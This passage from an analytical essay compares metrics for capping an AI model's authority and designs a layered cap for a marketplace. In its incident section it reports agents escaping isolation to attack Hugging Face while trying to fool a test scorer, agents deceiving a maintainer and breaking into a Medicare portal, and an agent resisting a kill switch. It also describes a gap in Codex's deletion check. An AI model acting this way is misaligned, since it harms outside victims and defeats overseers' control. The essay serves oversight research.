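where η is how much the AI's messages encourage reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With η = 0.1 and no fading, ε rises from 0.30 to 0.37 after one exchange and to about 0.76 after ten. The AI's influence has then grown 2.5-fold without any new permissions.

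Oberman also shows why a short test could miss this. If the AI's reward depends on approval, encouraging reliance increases that reward only when the relationship lasts long enough. In one of his examples, the AI's best strategy never encourages reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions. These results are proofs about a deliberately simple model, not observations of people. The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, and it always compares people's actions with how they would have acted at the start, even though their unassisted skills may decline.

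Researchers can also measure how much influence people lose. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) does this for a bystander by comparing how much information the bystander's actions carry about later states when the assistant follows its learned behavior and when it follows a reference behavior.

### Influence on later models

A model can also influence the world through the things it helps make, including later AI models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure.

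A permission list would describe a model's work on its successor's training program with entries such as "edit files" and "run experiments", the same entries it would use for a copy that maintains a website. But a change to a training program can affect every copy of the next release. If the change introduces a flaw, millions of copies might have it, including copies used by firms that never gave the earlier model access to anything. If the metric counts only the authority held by one exact file of weights, the earlier model's total would include none of what those copies can do.

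The 26 percent is a share of work, though, and Claude's influence could be much larger or smaller. If Claude ran experiments that staff would have run in the same way a month later, it mainly influenced timing. If it chose the training data for one important behavior, it might have had a large influence while leading a tiny share of the work. To find out, Anthropic would have to train the next model twice, once without Claude's help, and compare the two. That would be very expensive and still imperfect, because different staff decisions would change the second model too.

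### Reading influence in advance

There is generally no untreated world to compare against. The payments company can partly solve this problem by randomly assigning 1 percent of its million daily cases to human staff. If staff refund about 8 percent of their 10,000 cases, the standard error of their refund rate is √(0.08 × 0.92/10,000), or about 0.27 percentage points. One day of data would then be enough to detect a difference of more than about half a point between the copies' refund rate and the staff's.

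Such a comparison works only if the copies don't affect the cases that the staff handle. Suppose merchants have stopped contesting small claims because they expect the copies to grant them. They will also stop contesting the claims that reach human staff, since they can't tell in advance who will decide. Both groups of cases will look alike, and the company will conclude that the copies have had no influence on merchants.

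Attribution is harder when many people and systems contribute. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that AI systems can shape outcomes that nobody can fully attribute to any one person. A saver might ask two models for advice, read a newspaper article that a third helped write, and then talk to a friend. If any one of these would have persuaded the saver on its own, removing them one at a time gives each a score of zero, just as it did for the two copies that could delete the archive.

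The results may also arrive too late to help. Hackenburg and colleagues had to wait months and question participants again to learn how long persuasion lasted, and a flaw in a later model might not appear until many firms had connected the model to their systems.

Before release, a developer can still estimate what a copy can do in one conversation, regardless of how it usually behaves. As in the persuasion experiments, the developer would instruct the model to be as persuasive as it can and test it on consenting volunteers with low stakes. To estimate the total, the developer would also need to know how many people the copies will talk to, how often, and who else will be trying to persuade them. Most of this depends on customers the developer doesn't have yet.

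## Whether one number can track the ability to cause irreversible outcomes

Each of the five measures records something that matters, but none reliably rises and falls with the ability to cause irreversible outcomes. For each measure, it is easy to find two deployments that it ranks in the wrong order, without resorting to contrived examples.

### Five pairs in the wrong order

| Measure | Higher reading | Lower reading |
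|---|---|---|
| Compute | A million chat copies that can only read a public help page and answer questions: 20 billion tokens a day | One copy that can push software updates to a grid operator: 20,000 tokens a day |
| Money | 50,000 copies that buy office supplies from sellers who accept returns: $10 million a day | One copy that can send a hospital's patient records to anyone: $0 |
| Permissions | A coding copy in a test environment that staff rebuild every night: 400 outcomes within reach | One copy that can destroy the only key to a company's encrypted backups: 1 outcome |
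| Counts of actions | 20,000 copies that track parcels: 6 million tool calls a day | One copy that can open a dam's floodgates but never has: 0 calls |
| Influence | Copies that suggest songs: 10 million people listen to something different | One copy that can erase the only recordings of a dying language: 800 speakers affected |

In every row, most people would worry more about the deployment with the lower reading.

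The table shows each measure at its simplest, and a regulator could improve them, for example by counting the grid copy's tokens more heavily. That helps only up to a point if the measure adds up over copies. If a harmless copy scores h and a dangerous copy scores d, then N harmless copies outrank the dangerous one whenever

N × h > d.

If a copy of an AI system that controls a power grid counts a million times as much as a copy that chats with users, 1,000,001 chat copies have a higher total than the grid copy. A growing chat service would pass that number without gaining any new kind of power.

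The regulator could avoid this by scoring each chat copy at zero, but then somebody has to be sure that chat copies can't do anything that matters. A million of them could tell their users on the same morning to stop taking a common heart medicine, and some of those users might die. So even the first row, which looks like the clearest of the five, compares two different powers, since the grid copy can't give that advice and the chat copies can't cut off anyone's electricity. People who rank the grid copy higher are judging that a blackout is the bigger danger.

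### When one system can do more than another

Some comparisons don't need that kind of judgement. Let O(X) be the set of outcomes on the list that deployment X can bring about. If O(X) includes everything in O(Y) and at least one more outcome, then X has more authority than Y, whatever anyone thinks of the individual outcomes. Oberman compares positions of power the same way.

The trouble starts when each deployment can do something that the other can't. Suppose deployment X at the payments company can refund a customer, freeze an account and send a $1 million wire, while deployment Y can refund a customer and delete the archive of closed disputes. To score them, the company gives each outcome a weight w and adds up the weights. The refund appears on both sides and cancels out, so

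score of X − score of Y = w(freeze) + w(wire) − w(delete).

A company that is short of cash might give the wire a large weight and conclude that X has more authority. A company under court order to keep the archive as evidence might give deletion the largest weight and conclude that Y has more. Both companies have the same facts about what the copies can do, so further testing of the copies would not resolve the disagreement.

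This would be a minor problem if most pairs of deployments were comparable without weights. As a rough check, suppose that each deployment has an even chance of being able to bring about each of n outcomes, independently of the others. For any one outcome there are four equally likely combinations, and only one of them (X can, Y can't) stops Y from covering everything in X. The chance that Y covers X is therefore (3/4)ⁿ. Doubling this to allow for either direction, and subtracting the identical pairs that the doubling counts twice, gives

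chance that two deployments are comparable = 2 × (3/4)ⁿ − (1/2)ⁿ.

With the payments company's seven outcomes, this is about 26 percent. With 20 outcomes it is about 0.6 percent.

Real deployments are much less random than this. When a firm gives its copies another login or runs more of them, they can usually still cause the same outcomes as before, and may be able to cause new ones. For instance, Codex's Full Access mode covers everything in its Ask mode plus two more outcomes. A firm can therefore often tell whether last week's update gave its copies more authority without using weights. Comparing a bank's copies with a hospital's nearly always requires weights, which makes it harder to rank every AI system in the country.

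Amounts of the same thing are also easy to compare. Copies that can wire $10 million in a day from a given account can also wire $1 million, so one number is enough to measure that ability.

Each deployment could be given several numbers instead of one, chosen so that deployment X can cause every listed outcome that deployment Y can exactly when none of X's numbers is lower than Y's corresponding number. For a list of two or more outcomes, this requires at least as many numbers as there are outcomes.

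Suppose one deployment can only send the wire and another can do everything except send it. The second lacks an ability that the first has, so the first must score higher on at least one number. The same reasoning applies to the archive. Now suppose that a single number gave the higher score in both cases.

- "Only the wire" beats "everything except the wire", which covers "only the archive" and so scores at least as high as it does.
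- "Only the archive" beats "everything except the archive", which covers "only the wire" and so scores at least as high as it does.

"Only the wire" would then have a higher score than itself, which is impossible. Each outcome therefore needs its own number. The payments company would need seven numbers for its seven outcomes, and at that point it might as well publish the list. (A shorter set could work if some combinations of outcomes never occur in practice, as with the wires of different sizes.)

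Using weights is still legitimate. Courts routinely weigh different harms against each other, and a regulator can do so openly. People who disagree about exact weights may also agree on limits to them. For example, suppose everyone accepts that destroying the key to the only backups is at least 1,000 times as bad as any outcome in the test environment that staff rebuild every night. Under every set of weights that anyone accepts, the copy that can destroy the key then scores at least 1,000, and the coding copy scores at most 400. This kind of comparison is much more trustworthy than one that depends on somebody's preferred weights, but it leaves many pairs unranked, probably including the grid copy and the chat copies.

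### Expected loss

An economist might object that people already have a single number for comparing unlike risks. For each outcome, multiply the chance that it happens in a year, p, by the loss it would cause, L:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

This would rank a blackout against a stolen treasury, provided someone assigns a dollar value to both. It also suits frequent, modest losses. If the copies that handle purchasing waste about $1 million a year on wrong orders, the firm can check that figure against its accounts and decide whether their work is worth the loss.

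Expected losses from rare events are much harder to estimate. Suppose a bad software update to the grid would cost $10 billion. One engineer thinks the chance of a copy causing this is 1 in 1,000 per year, which makes the expected loss $10 million a year. Another thinks it is 1 in a million, which makes it $10,000 a year. The grid copy's expected loss is ten times that of the purchasing copies on the first estimate and a hundredth of it on the second.

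Operating experience won't settle the argument for a very long time. If nothing goes wrong for T years, we can be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of failure is below about 3/T, so showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without a failure. Watching 3,000 similar copies of a grid AI for one year would provide the same evidence only if the copies fail independently, and copies that share weights may not. Aircraft engineers estimate the chance of rare failures by combining the failure rates of parts they have tested many times, but nothing comparable is available yet for AI copies.

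Expected loss also falls when a model seems trustworthy, so a cap on it would let a firm give a well-behaved model almost unlimited access. Because expected loss is an average, it can be the same for a steady stream of small losses as for a rare loss large enough to ruin the company.

### Counting lost options

A different approach asks how many options an action destroys. Krakovna and colleagues developed it in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), as a penalty to stop AI systems from causing needless damage during a task. They compare the current state of the world with a *baseline*, meaning the state the world would otherwise be in. Let R(x, s) be a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the system can get from state x to state s. Then

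relative reachability loss = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(now, s)).

The loss is 0 if an action leaves every state as easy to reach as before, and 1/2 if it puts half of the states permanently out of reach. Slow repairs count as partial losses, because R is multiplied by γ for every step it takes to reach a state. With γ = 0.99 per hour, a state that staff can restore in eight hours keeps 0.99⁸, or 92 percent, of its value, while one that takes two weeks keeps only 3 percent. This fits the idea that irreversibility depends on a time limit, and no other measure discussed so far has that dependence built in.

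Krakovna and colleagues designed the score for an action a system takes. To turn it into a measure of authority, someone could calculate the largest loss the copies can cause. The result would still depend heavily on two choices.

The first is the baseline. If the baseline is the state of the world when the system started, the system gets blamed for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a system that takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating it would change the starting state. If the baseline is what would have happened without the system, the system may undo its own work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt then puts it back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. Their preferred baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which avoids both mistakes.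 It is a sensible choice for training a robot, but for the payments company someone would still have to define "doing nothing" when thousands of customers are waiting for a decision.

The other choice is how to describe the states, which can change the score greatly. Suppose a copy can permanently delete any of a hospital's 1,000 patient records. If the description lists which records survive, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. Deleting one record rules out the half in which that record survives, so the loss is 0.5. If the description gives only *how many* records survive, there are 1,001 states, from none to all. Deleting one record rules out only the state with all 1,000, so the loss is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The same deletion therefore scores about 500 times higher under the first description.

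Deleting all 1,000 records scores almost 1 under either description, but this is only twice as bad as deleting one record under the first and 1,000 times as bad under the second. The second seems closer to what the hospital would think, but only because someone already knew that the number of records matters more than which ones they are. Choosing the description is therefore another way of choosing weights. A description can also easily leave something out. If it doesn't cover what strangers know about patients, publishing all the records has a loss of zero.

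### Crude numbers as upper bounds

A crude number can still be useful if it sets an upper bound. Copies of a system can't do anything without compute, so a firm that cuts their compute to zero also cuts their authority to zero, even if compute is otherwise a poor way to rank systems. A limit above zero still rules out any outcome that requires more operations than the copies have.

The bound is only as accurate as the estimate of the least compute needed to cause the outcome. The payments company's copies use about 20,000 tokens on each dispute, but a copy that skipped all the reading might issue a refund with 2,000. Refunding more than $1 million in $200 payments takes 5,001 refunds, or about 10 million tokens. To rule out that outcome by limiting compute alone, the company would have to keep its copies below 10 million tokens a day. At their normal rate, this is enough for only about 500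 of the company's million disputes.

The bound is useless for the wire transfer. A wire also takes about 2,000 tokens, so a compute limit that lets the copies settle even one dispute a day lets them send ten wires.

Compute works much better as a bound on outcomes that require a great deal of text. If a persuasive conversation takes 5,000 tokens, talking to 10 million voters on the day before an election would take 50 billion tokens, more than the payments company's 20 billion a day. Money gives a similar bound on purchases, but not on transfers from someone else's accounts.

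### The July attack on Hugging Face

The measures can be tried on several incidents from 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Between July 8 and July 13 they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

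The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. One internal research model was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also contributed.

The July attack is important evidence for how to add up copies. In the team games that Sinishaw and colleagues ran, copies that couldn't communicate were bad at splitting up roles. The agents in the attack could communicate, and they divided the work among themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the group useful information. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even long-running single agents of similar ability probably couldn't have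 reached. The agents also duplicated work and ignored each other's requests, and it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped them. Still, treating copies as one holder looks like a less extreme assumption after the attack, at least for copies that have any way to leave each other messages.

A count of agents before the attack would have shown the attackers as a small part of the total, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. The amount of compute they used isn't public. OpenAI says the agents pooled work and computing power across separate runs, so a compute limit on each run wouldn't have limited what was available to the group. Their known actions depended on access rather than spending, so the total of their budgets would probably have been close to zero, but nobody has published a figure.

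Permissions on paper would have been falsely reassuring, because the settings allowed neither internet access nor contact between agents. Effective permission had already grown well beyond those settings. OpenAI's timeline shows that agents had unintended internet access in May and administrator access to an internal service in June. Someone who tested what the agents could do instead of reading the settings would have had at least two weeks' warning.

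The number of actions was also a warning sign. By July 4, the agents were using that internal service so heavily that it failed, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Its staff closed one known weakness and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and the tests resumed. One internal team had noticed the messages in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know how significant they were. So two of the five measures could have been high enough to cause alarm before the attack began, but the people making decisions didn't have the readings in a form that made the need to stop clear.

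Once the attack was under way, the victim, Hugging Face, had the best count of events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events, or about 25 for each agent involved. But when Hugging Face published that account on July 16, it didn't know which model was responsible. Nobody could have added those events to any model's total until OpenAI made the connection four days later.

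Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that every destructive request the agents made to cloud services was a simulation. A count of destructive actions would therefore have been zero, even though the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. It is unknown whether real versions of those requests would have worked.

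Hugging Face repaired part of the damage by rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials, and it found no tampering with the public models it hosts. But agents also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, and deleting the dataset can't remove any copies that people saved.

### 122 test runs in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident in the same month. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the open internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI's investigation has found no evidence of real-world harm.

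Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), compared with 1 of 35 (3 percent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The five other models took none in their combined 44 runs.

A measure based on permissions would have largely missed these differences. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so all seven models would have scored much the same, as would older models. AISI says that it judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The permission stayed the same while models became able to do more with it. Training compute might have reflected some of that change, which is a reason to track it alongside permissions. However, the results can't show whether the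 other five models were unable to do these things or just didn't try.

A count would not have helped before the tests, and would have helped little during them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they were closer to a few events than to 19. The behavior began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and shut everything down within about an hour. Counting each run separately would also have missed a connection between the runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up.

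If the agent could get the code accepted only through the software maintainer, AuthorityLens would give the agent half the credit for that outcome, because it needed one other participant. That seems about right in principle, but the maintainer never agreed to act as a safeguard in a British government test, and the agent was doing its best to deceive them. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A measure that gives an agent less authority because somebody has to approve its work should at least account for how hard that person is to fool.

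### One agent and a Medicare portal

The third case involved a single agent, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On June 19, while researching medical spending in Australia, it failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages the government released in late November.

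OpenAI reviewed billions of evaluation and training runs and had noted the case internally by August 12, about eight weeks after it happened. On September 10, it emailed the agency that runs the portal, saying it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information, deleted anything or kept a way to get back in.

No total could have given a useful warning here. One agent uses a negligible share of OpenAI's compute, and one run among billions wouldn't visibly change a count of runs or actions. The agent's budget, if it had one, and its exact permissions aren't public, although nothing suggests that anyone gave it permission to enter the portal. Anyone estimating its influence beforehand would probably have estimated the influence of a research summary.

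According to the email, the agent also created a small test file on the server and read it back. That did no harm, but an agent that can create a file on a server may also be able to change or delete others. We don't know whether this one could. If it could, its authority briefly included the ability to damage government records, and the only trace was a file that nobody at the agency noticed for almost three months.

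Here are the readings just before each event, as far as anyone has published them.

| Measure | Hugging Face | AISI's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Tens of thousands of agents; operations unknown | 122 runs; operations unknown | One agent; operations unknown |
| Money | Unknown, probably near zero | Unknown | Unknown |
| Permissions on paper | No internet, no contact between agents | Open internet access | Unknown in detail |
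| Effective permission | Internet and administrator access already gained in earlier runs | Included contact with real people | Wider than intended; limits unknown |
| Counts of actions | Heavy traffic in early July | Unknown | One run among billions |
| Influence | No known estimate | No known estimate | No known estimate |

### How much the incidents can prove

The Medicare portal case is enough to refute the claim that one agent with a small share of the compute can't get into a government system. But a handful of cases can't show that a measure works, because that also requires readings from times when nothing went wrong. For example, heavy traffic preceded the attack on Hugging Face. An alarm based on traffic would be excellent if OpenAI's agents almost never produced similar traffic while doing harmless work, but if they did so every month, it would have staff investigating constantly.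 OpenAI hasn't published figures on how often harmless work produces such traffic.

These are also cases that someone noticed and disclosed. Hugging Face detected an intrusion, AISI's monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and OpenAI found the Medicare case by searching old records. Incidents that produce a lot of activity are easier to notice, so known incidents will make counts look like a better metric than they are. It is unclear whether quiet incidents, like the Medicare case, are much more common than three examples suggest.

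The public record of incidents also depends on what developers disclose. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki site, only after Reuters published a story about it. Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they currently decide whether to notify anyone. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had gained access to at least four Australian government sites by September. Anthropic told the parliament that it had searched hundreds of millions of its own logs and found no similar case on Australian sites, which is useful evidence about one developer and one country.

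The conditions were unusual too. OpenAI and AISI had reduced the safeguards on purpose, and some of the agents had impossible tasks or believed they did. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings.

The most serious limitation is that the harm was mostly recoverable. The incidents are therefore good evidence about whether agents can exceed their permissions, but weak evidence about which measure best tracks irreversible outcomes. The clearest example of an irreversible outcome in ordinary use comes from Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), which describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list. This achieved what the agent's user had asked for, but in a way the user hadn't approved, and the agent couldn't put the customer back. The agent would have had a low reading on all five measures, which would have been about right in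 this case, since losing a place on a waiting list is a minor harm for most people. But the readings would have been just as low if the list had been for a kidney transplant, where losing a place could be a serious harm.

Australia's government plans to introduce a law next year that will require AI companies to report such breaches, which should reduce the problem of voluntary disclosure there. The reports would be far more useful for choosing between metrics if they also gave each agent's compute, permissions and recent activity, and the same information for similar agents that caused no trouble.

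## Setting a cap with the measures that exist

None of the five measures is good enough to be the only limit on a model's total authority, but a company can now combine them into a workable cap in seven steps.

1. List the irreversible outcomes that matter.
2. Find the smallest groups able to cause each one, counting all copies of the model as one holder.
3. Remove the routes that the model could take alone, or make a person's agreement necessary.
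4. Set ceilings on compute, money and rates of action as backstops.
5. Name who reads each measure, and how often.
6. Decide in advance what happens at each ceiling.
7. Revise all of this on fixed dates.

The work on access comes before the ceilings because a ceiling tight enough to prevent one disastrous action would usually prevent most useful work too.

### Six outcomes and 200,000 copies

Suppose a company runs an online marketplace and supplies card readers to 400,000 shops. It uses 200,000 copies of one model, of which 160,000 answer customers, 30,000 write and release software, and 10,000 pay the shops their earnings. The company counts an outcome as irreversible if it can't undo the outcome within three days for less than $5 million, and it lists six such outcomes.

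| Outcome | Fewest copies needed | Change the company makes | Who can cause it afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $40 million leaves in payments nobody can recall | 801 | Staff must release anything above a total limit | The model and a clerk |
| Outsiders get the records of more than 10,000 customers | 1 | Copies can email only the customer in the case, and lose access to the live database | Nobody, by any known route |
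| The record of what each shop is owed disappears, with all its backups | 2 | One set of backups goes offline | Nobody, by any known route |
| A faulty release disables more than 100,000 card readers for over three days | 2 | An engineer must approve each release beyond the first 4,000 readers | The model and an engineer |
| More than 100,000 customers get the same dangerous safety advice | 5,001 | None | The model alone |
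| Copies hold logins that staff can't withdraw within three days | 2 | Copies lose the right to create accounts | Nobody, by any known route |

The figure of 801 comes from the payment settings. Each payments copy may send $50,000 a day, so it takes 801 copies to send more than $40 million in a day. All 10,000 could send $500 million. Where the table gives two copies, one makes a request and the other approves it, which is no check if both run the same model. The model can therefore cause all six outcomes alone at the start, but only one after the changes.

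The customer records need two changes because there are two routes. If the company only stopped its service copies from emailing strangers, a single software copy could still export the whole database. Chen and colleagues give the general rule that a company has to close every route to an outcome to put it out of reach. Requiring an extra participant is just as demanding, because the change fails if the company overlooks one route that doesn't need that participant.

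Some controls check each request, and others limit what a program can reach once it is running. This difference can determine whether a change works. Chen and colleagues found a gap in Codex's check on deletion commands. An assistant could open an ordinary command window, which the check allowed, and then send the deletion through that window without another check. Codex's sandbox (a barrier around running programs) still blocked the deletion of files outside the assistant's workspace unless a reviewer approved it. OpenCode had a similar gap and no sandbox, so its assistant could delete files outside the workspace without approval. The researchers reported both gaps privately in September 2026.

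The marketplace should therefore prefer a mail server that can send only to the address on the customer's account. A filter for suspicious emails is easier to install, but a copy might get around it by rewording the email.

### Ceilings, readers and responses

The model can still give dangerous advice because the company can't have a person read every message. The company needs to cap the rate of conversations instead, and the other caps guard against routes to harm that it has missed.

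| Measure | Usual reading | Ceiling | Who reads it | At the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 300 billion tokens a day | 375 billion | Cloud provider, every hour | No new copies start |
| Payments nobody can recall | $24 million in 24 hours | $40 million | Payment gateway, before each payment | Staff must release the rest |
| Card readers updated without an engineer's approval | 2,000 a day | 4,000 | Release system, before each release | The release stops |
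| Conversations | 162,000 in the busiest hour | 180,000 | Service desk, continuously | New customers wait |
| Listed outcomes the model can cause alone | 1 | 1 | Security team, every week and after each new tool | Staff withdraw the new access, then investigate |

The compute ceiling leaves room for about 75,000 extra service copies, each using a million tokens a day, so it would catch unregistered copies only if there were a large number of them. It does not protect the money, because 801 payments copies use about 0.5 percent of the usual tokens.

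In addition to the conversation ceiling, staff read 100 recent conversations every half hour. At 180,000 conversations an hour, at most 90,000 customers can hear bad advice between two checks. A slower fault that affected 1 percent of conversations would take about three days to reach 100,000 people. One check would miss it 37 percent of the time, but staff would almost certainly find it within six hours, after about 8,000 customers had heard the advice. Both calculations assume staff recognize bad advice when they read it and can stop the copies at once.

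The ceiling that binds is the one on payments. The company can lose $40 million and still pay its shops, so

daily ceiling = tolerable loss ÷ days until somebody notices.

At first, staff check the payments only on weekdays. A fault on Friday evening could run for two and a half days, so the ceiling has to be $16 million a day. The usual payments come to $24 million a day, so the ceiling would hold up $8 million of them every day. The company decides to pay for weekend checks, which shortens the delay to one day and raises the ceiling to $40 million a day.

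Payments rarely reach the new ceiling, but after a big sale the shops are due $52 million. The gateway lets the copies send $40 million, and staff have to release the other $12 million. If staff release the 600 largest payments, which average $20,000, and spend five minutes on each, the work takes 50 hours, or about a day for seven people.

The gateway should add up payments over the previous 24 hours. If it reset at midnight, as a broker's daily limit does, the copies could send $40 million just before midnight and another $40 million just after.

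These responses have to work without the copies' cooperation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that didn't respond to a kill switch, got past several fail-safes and kept running until staff stopped it by hand. The gateway can refuse a payment regardless of what the copy does.

They also have to be fast. The bill, which Anthropic supports, covers risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. An independent evaluator who found such a risk would have to report it to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, and the department would then ask a federal judge to stop the model's release. That may be fast enough for deciding on a release, but in 72 hours the marketplace's payments copies could send $1.5 billion under their original limits.

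### Revising the ceilings

The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to review the list of high-risk uses every year but to change the compute threshold only "when necessary", according to the Commission's AI Act Service Desk (2025).

A fixed date is better for a cap because somebody has to check the cap even when nothing seems wrong, and gains in efficiency loosen a compute cap without any visible event. The marketplace could make every cap expire after three months unless a named manager renews it. It should also repeat the search for routes whenever it adds a tool or adopts a new release of the model.

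Business growth alone doesn't justify raising a ceiling. If the usual payments rise from $24 million to $36 million but the company can still afford to lose only $40 million, the ceiling should stay where it is. If the company's reserves grow and it can afford to lose $50 million, the ceiling can rise to $50 million.

A schedule for requesting changes can also limit bargaining over a cap. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, if the Commission has designated a model as a systemic risk, its developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons. A similar rule could apply to managers who want a higher cap in the middle of a sale.

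### Who can see what

The marketplace can read most of its own measures. Hardly anybody can read them for all copies of the model.

| | Developer | Cloud provider | Customer (the marketplace) | Bank | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Those it runs itself | Those it runs as a service; otherwise only rented machines | Its own | None | What others report |
| Compute | On its own service | On its own machines | Its own use | None | What others report |
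| Permissions | Tools that appear in requests to its service | Access to its own cloud systems | Its own settings, and effective permission if it tests them | Who may sign for an account | What it asks for |
| Payments | Requests to pay, but often not the result | Little | Its own | All payments through its accounts, but seldom which model sent them | What others report |
| People reached | Users of its own apps | Firms that rent the model | Its own customers | None | What others report |

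*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research service, provides some of the best evidence on the last row. It defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly. Only the firms that make the model available have usable counts, and even those can be far too low because many customers connect through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. The API's operator would count the marketplace as one user, although its copies hold 3.2 million conversations a day.

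Röttger and colleagues also considered measures that don't depend on company data, but rejected them. Surveys fail because people often don't know which version of a model they are using. Downloads, search traffic and news coverage are public but only loosely related to use.

At least four totals are therefore beyond any single party today, at least for a model that several firms offer:

- the number of copies running everywhere
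- the money that all those copies could move
- the number of people they reach
- the outcomes that copies at different firms could cause together.

The number of people is probably the easiest measure to fix. Röttger and colleagues propose that firms of any size report monthly users for each model if they serve more than a set number of users, and that the authority add up the reports. They expect double counting of users to be negligible. Double counting of copies could be much worse. If the developer, the cloud provider and the marketplace each reported the same 200,000 copies, the total would be 600,000. Only the firm that runs the weights should report copies.

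Money is harder to measure, because banks would first need to know which model is behind each payment. Joint outcomes are harder still, because a regulator would need to know every firm's effective permissions in enough detail to find combinations that no firm could find alone. Until that information is available, a cap on a whole model can cover compute and known copies, but caps on money and access have to be set company by company.

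### Separate ceilings or one score

Managers may prefer a single score to five ceilings. Suppose the marketplace divides each of the four numerical readings by its ceiling and takes the average. On the day of the big sale, if the copies sent the whole $52 million, the readings would be:

| Measure | Share of its ceiling |
|---|---|
| Compute | 80% |
| Payments | 130% |
| Card readers | 50% |
| Conversations | 90% |
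| Average | 87.5% |

The score is below 100 percent, so the payments would go through. They could reach $72 million before the score hit its limit, or $92 million if the company paused all software releases that day. Pausing releases doesn't make a payment recoverable, so it shouldn't raise the limit on payments.

Giving payments half the weight would raise the score to about 102 percent and stop some payments. But a different set of readings would need a different weight, and low readings can offset a high one in any weighted average. Using the highest reading as the score would prevent this, but that is the same as setting separate ceilings.

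A combined score has some advantages over separate ceilings. If each of four ceilings causes a needless stop on 1 percent of days, independently of the others, the company faces a needless stop on about 14 days a year, compared with about four for a single score with the same error rate. Separate ceilings also allow a day when every reading is at 99 percent of its limit, which may be worse than a day when one reading is at 101 percent. The marketplace can address this second problem by adding a warning for days when several readings are high, as long as a low reading never offsets a high one.

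Bank regulators adopted a separate limit after a weighted measure had given false comfort. Risk-weighted rules compare a bank's capital, the money that absorbs its losses, with its assets after counting safe assets for less. BIS's *Basel III leverage ratio framework*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, explains that before the 2008 financial crisis many banks took on too much debt while their risk-weighted ratios seemed strong. Regulators kept those ratios and added a cruder one. As IFLR's *PRIMER* explains, the main difference is that the leverage ratio doesn't adjust assets for risk:

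leverage ratio = capital ÷ total exposure.

The Basel Committee's *Leverage ratio* standard calls this a "backstop" and sets a minimum of 3 percent. Two invented banks, each with $2 billion in capital, show why both ratios are useful.

| | Assets | Assets after risk weights | Risk-weighted ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with "safe" assets | $100 billion | $10 billion | 20% | 2% |
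| Bank with risky loans | $30 billion | $45 billion | 4.4% | 6.7% |

The first bank looks excellent until a loss of just over 2 percent on its safe assets wipes out its capital. That bank fails the leverage ratio, but the second one would pass it easily, even though its loans are much riskier. A bank has to satisfy both rules, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other.

For AI, the outcome list corresponds to the risk-weighted rule, because it depends on judgment about what is dangerous. Ceilings on compute and money correspond to the leverage ratio. The leverage ratio's exposure figure also includes off-balance-sheet items, just as a measure of authority should include powers that copies haven't used. The comparison is weaker on timing. Banks have to meet the 3 percent minimum at all times but normally calculate it at the end of each quarter, and a payments copy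 could break a ceiling and empty an account long before a quarterly reading.

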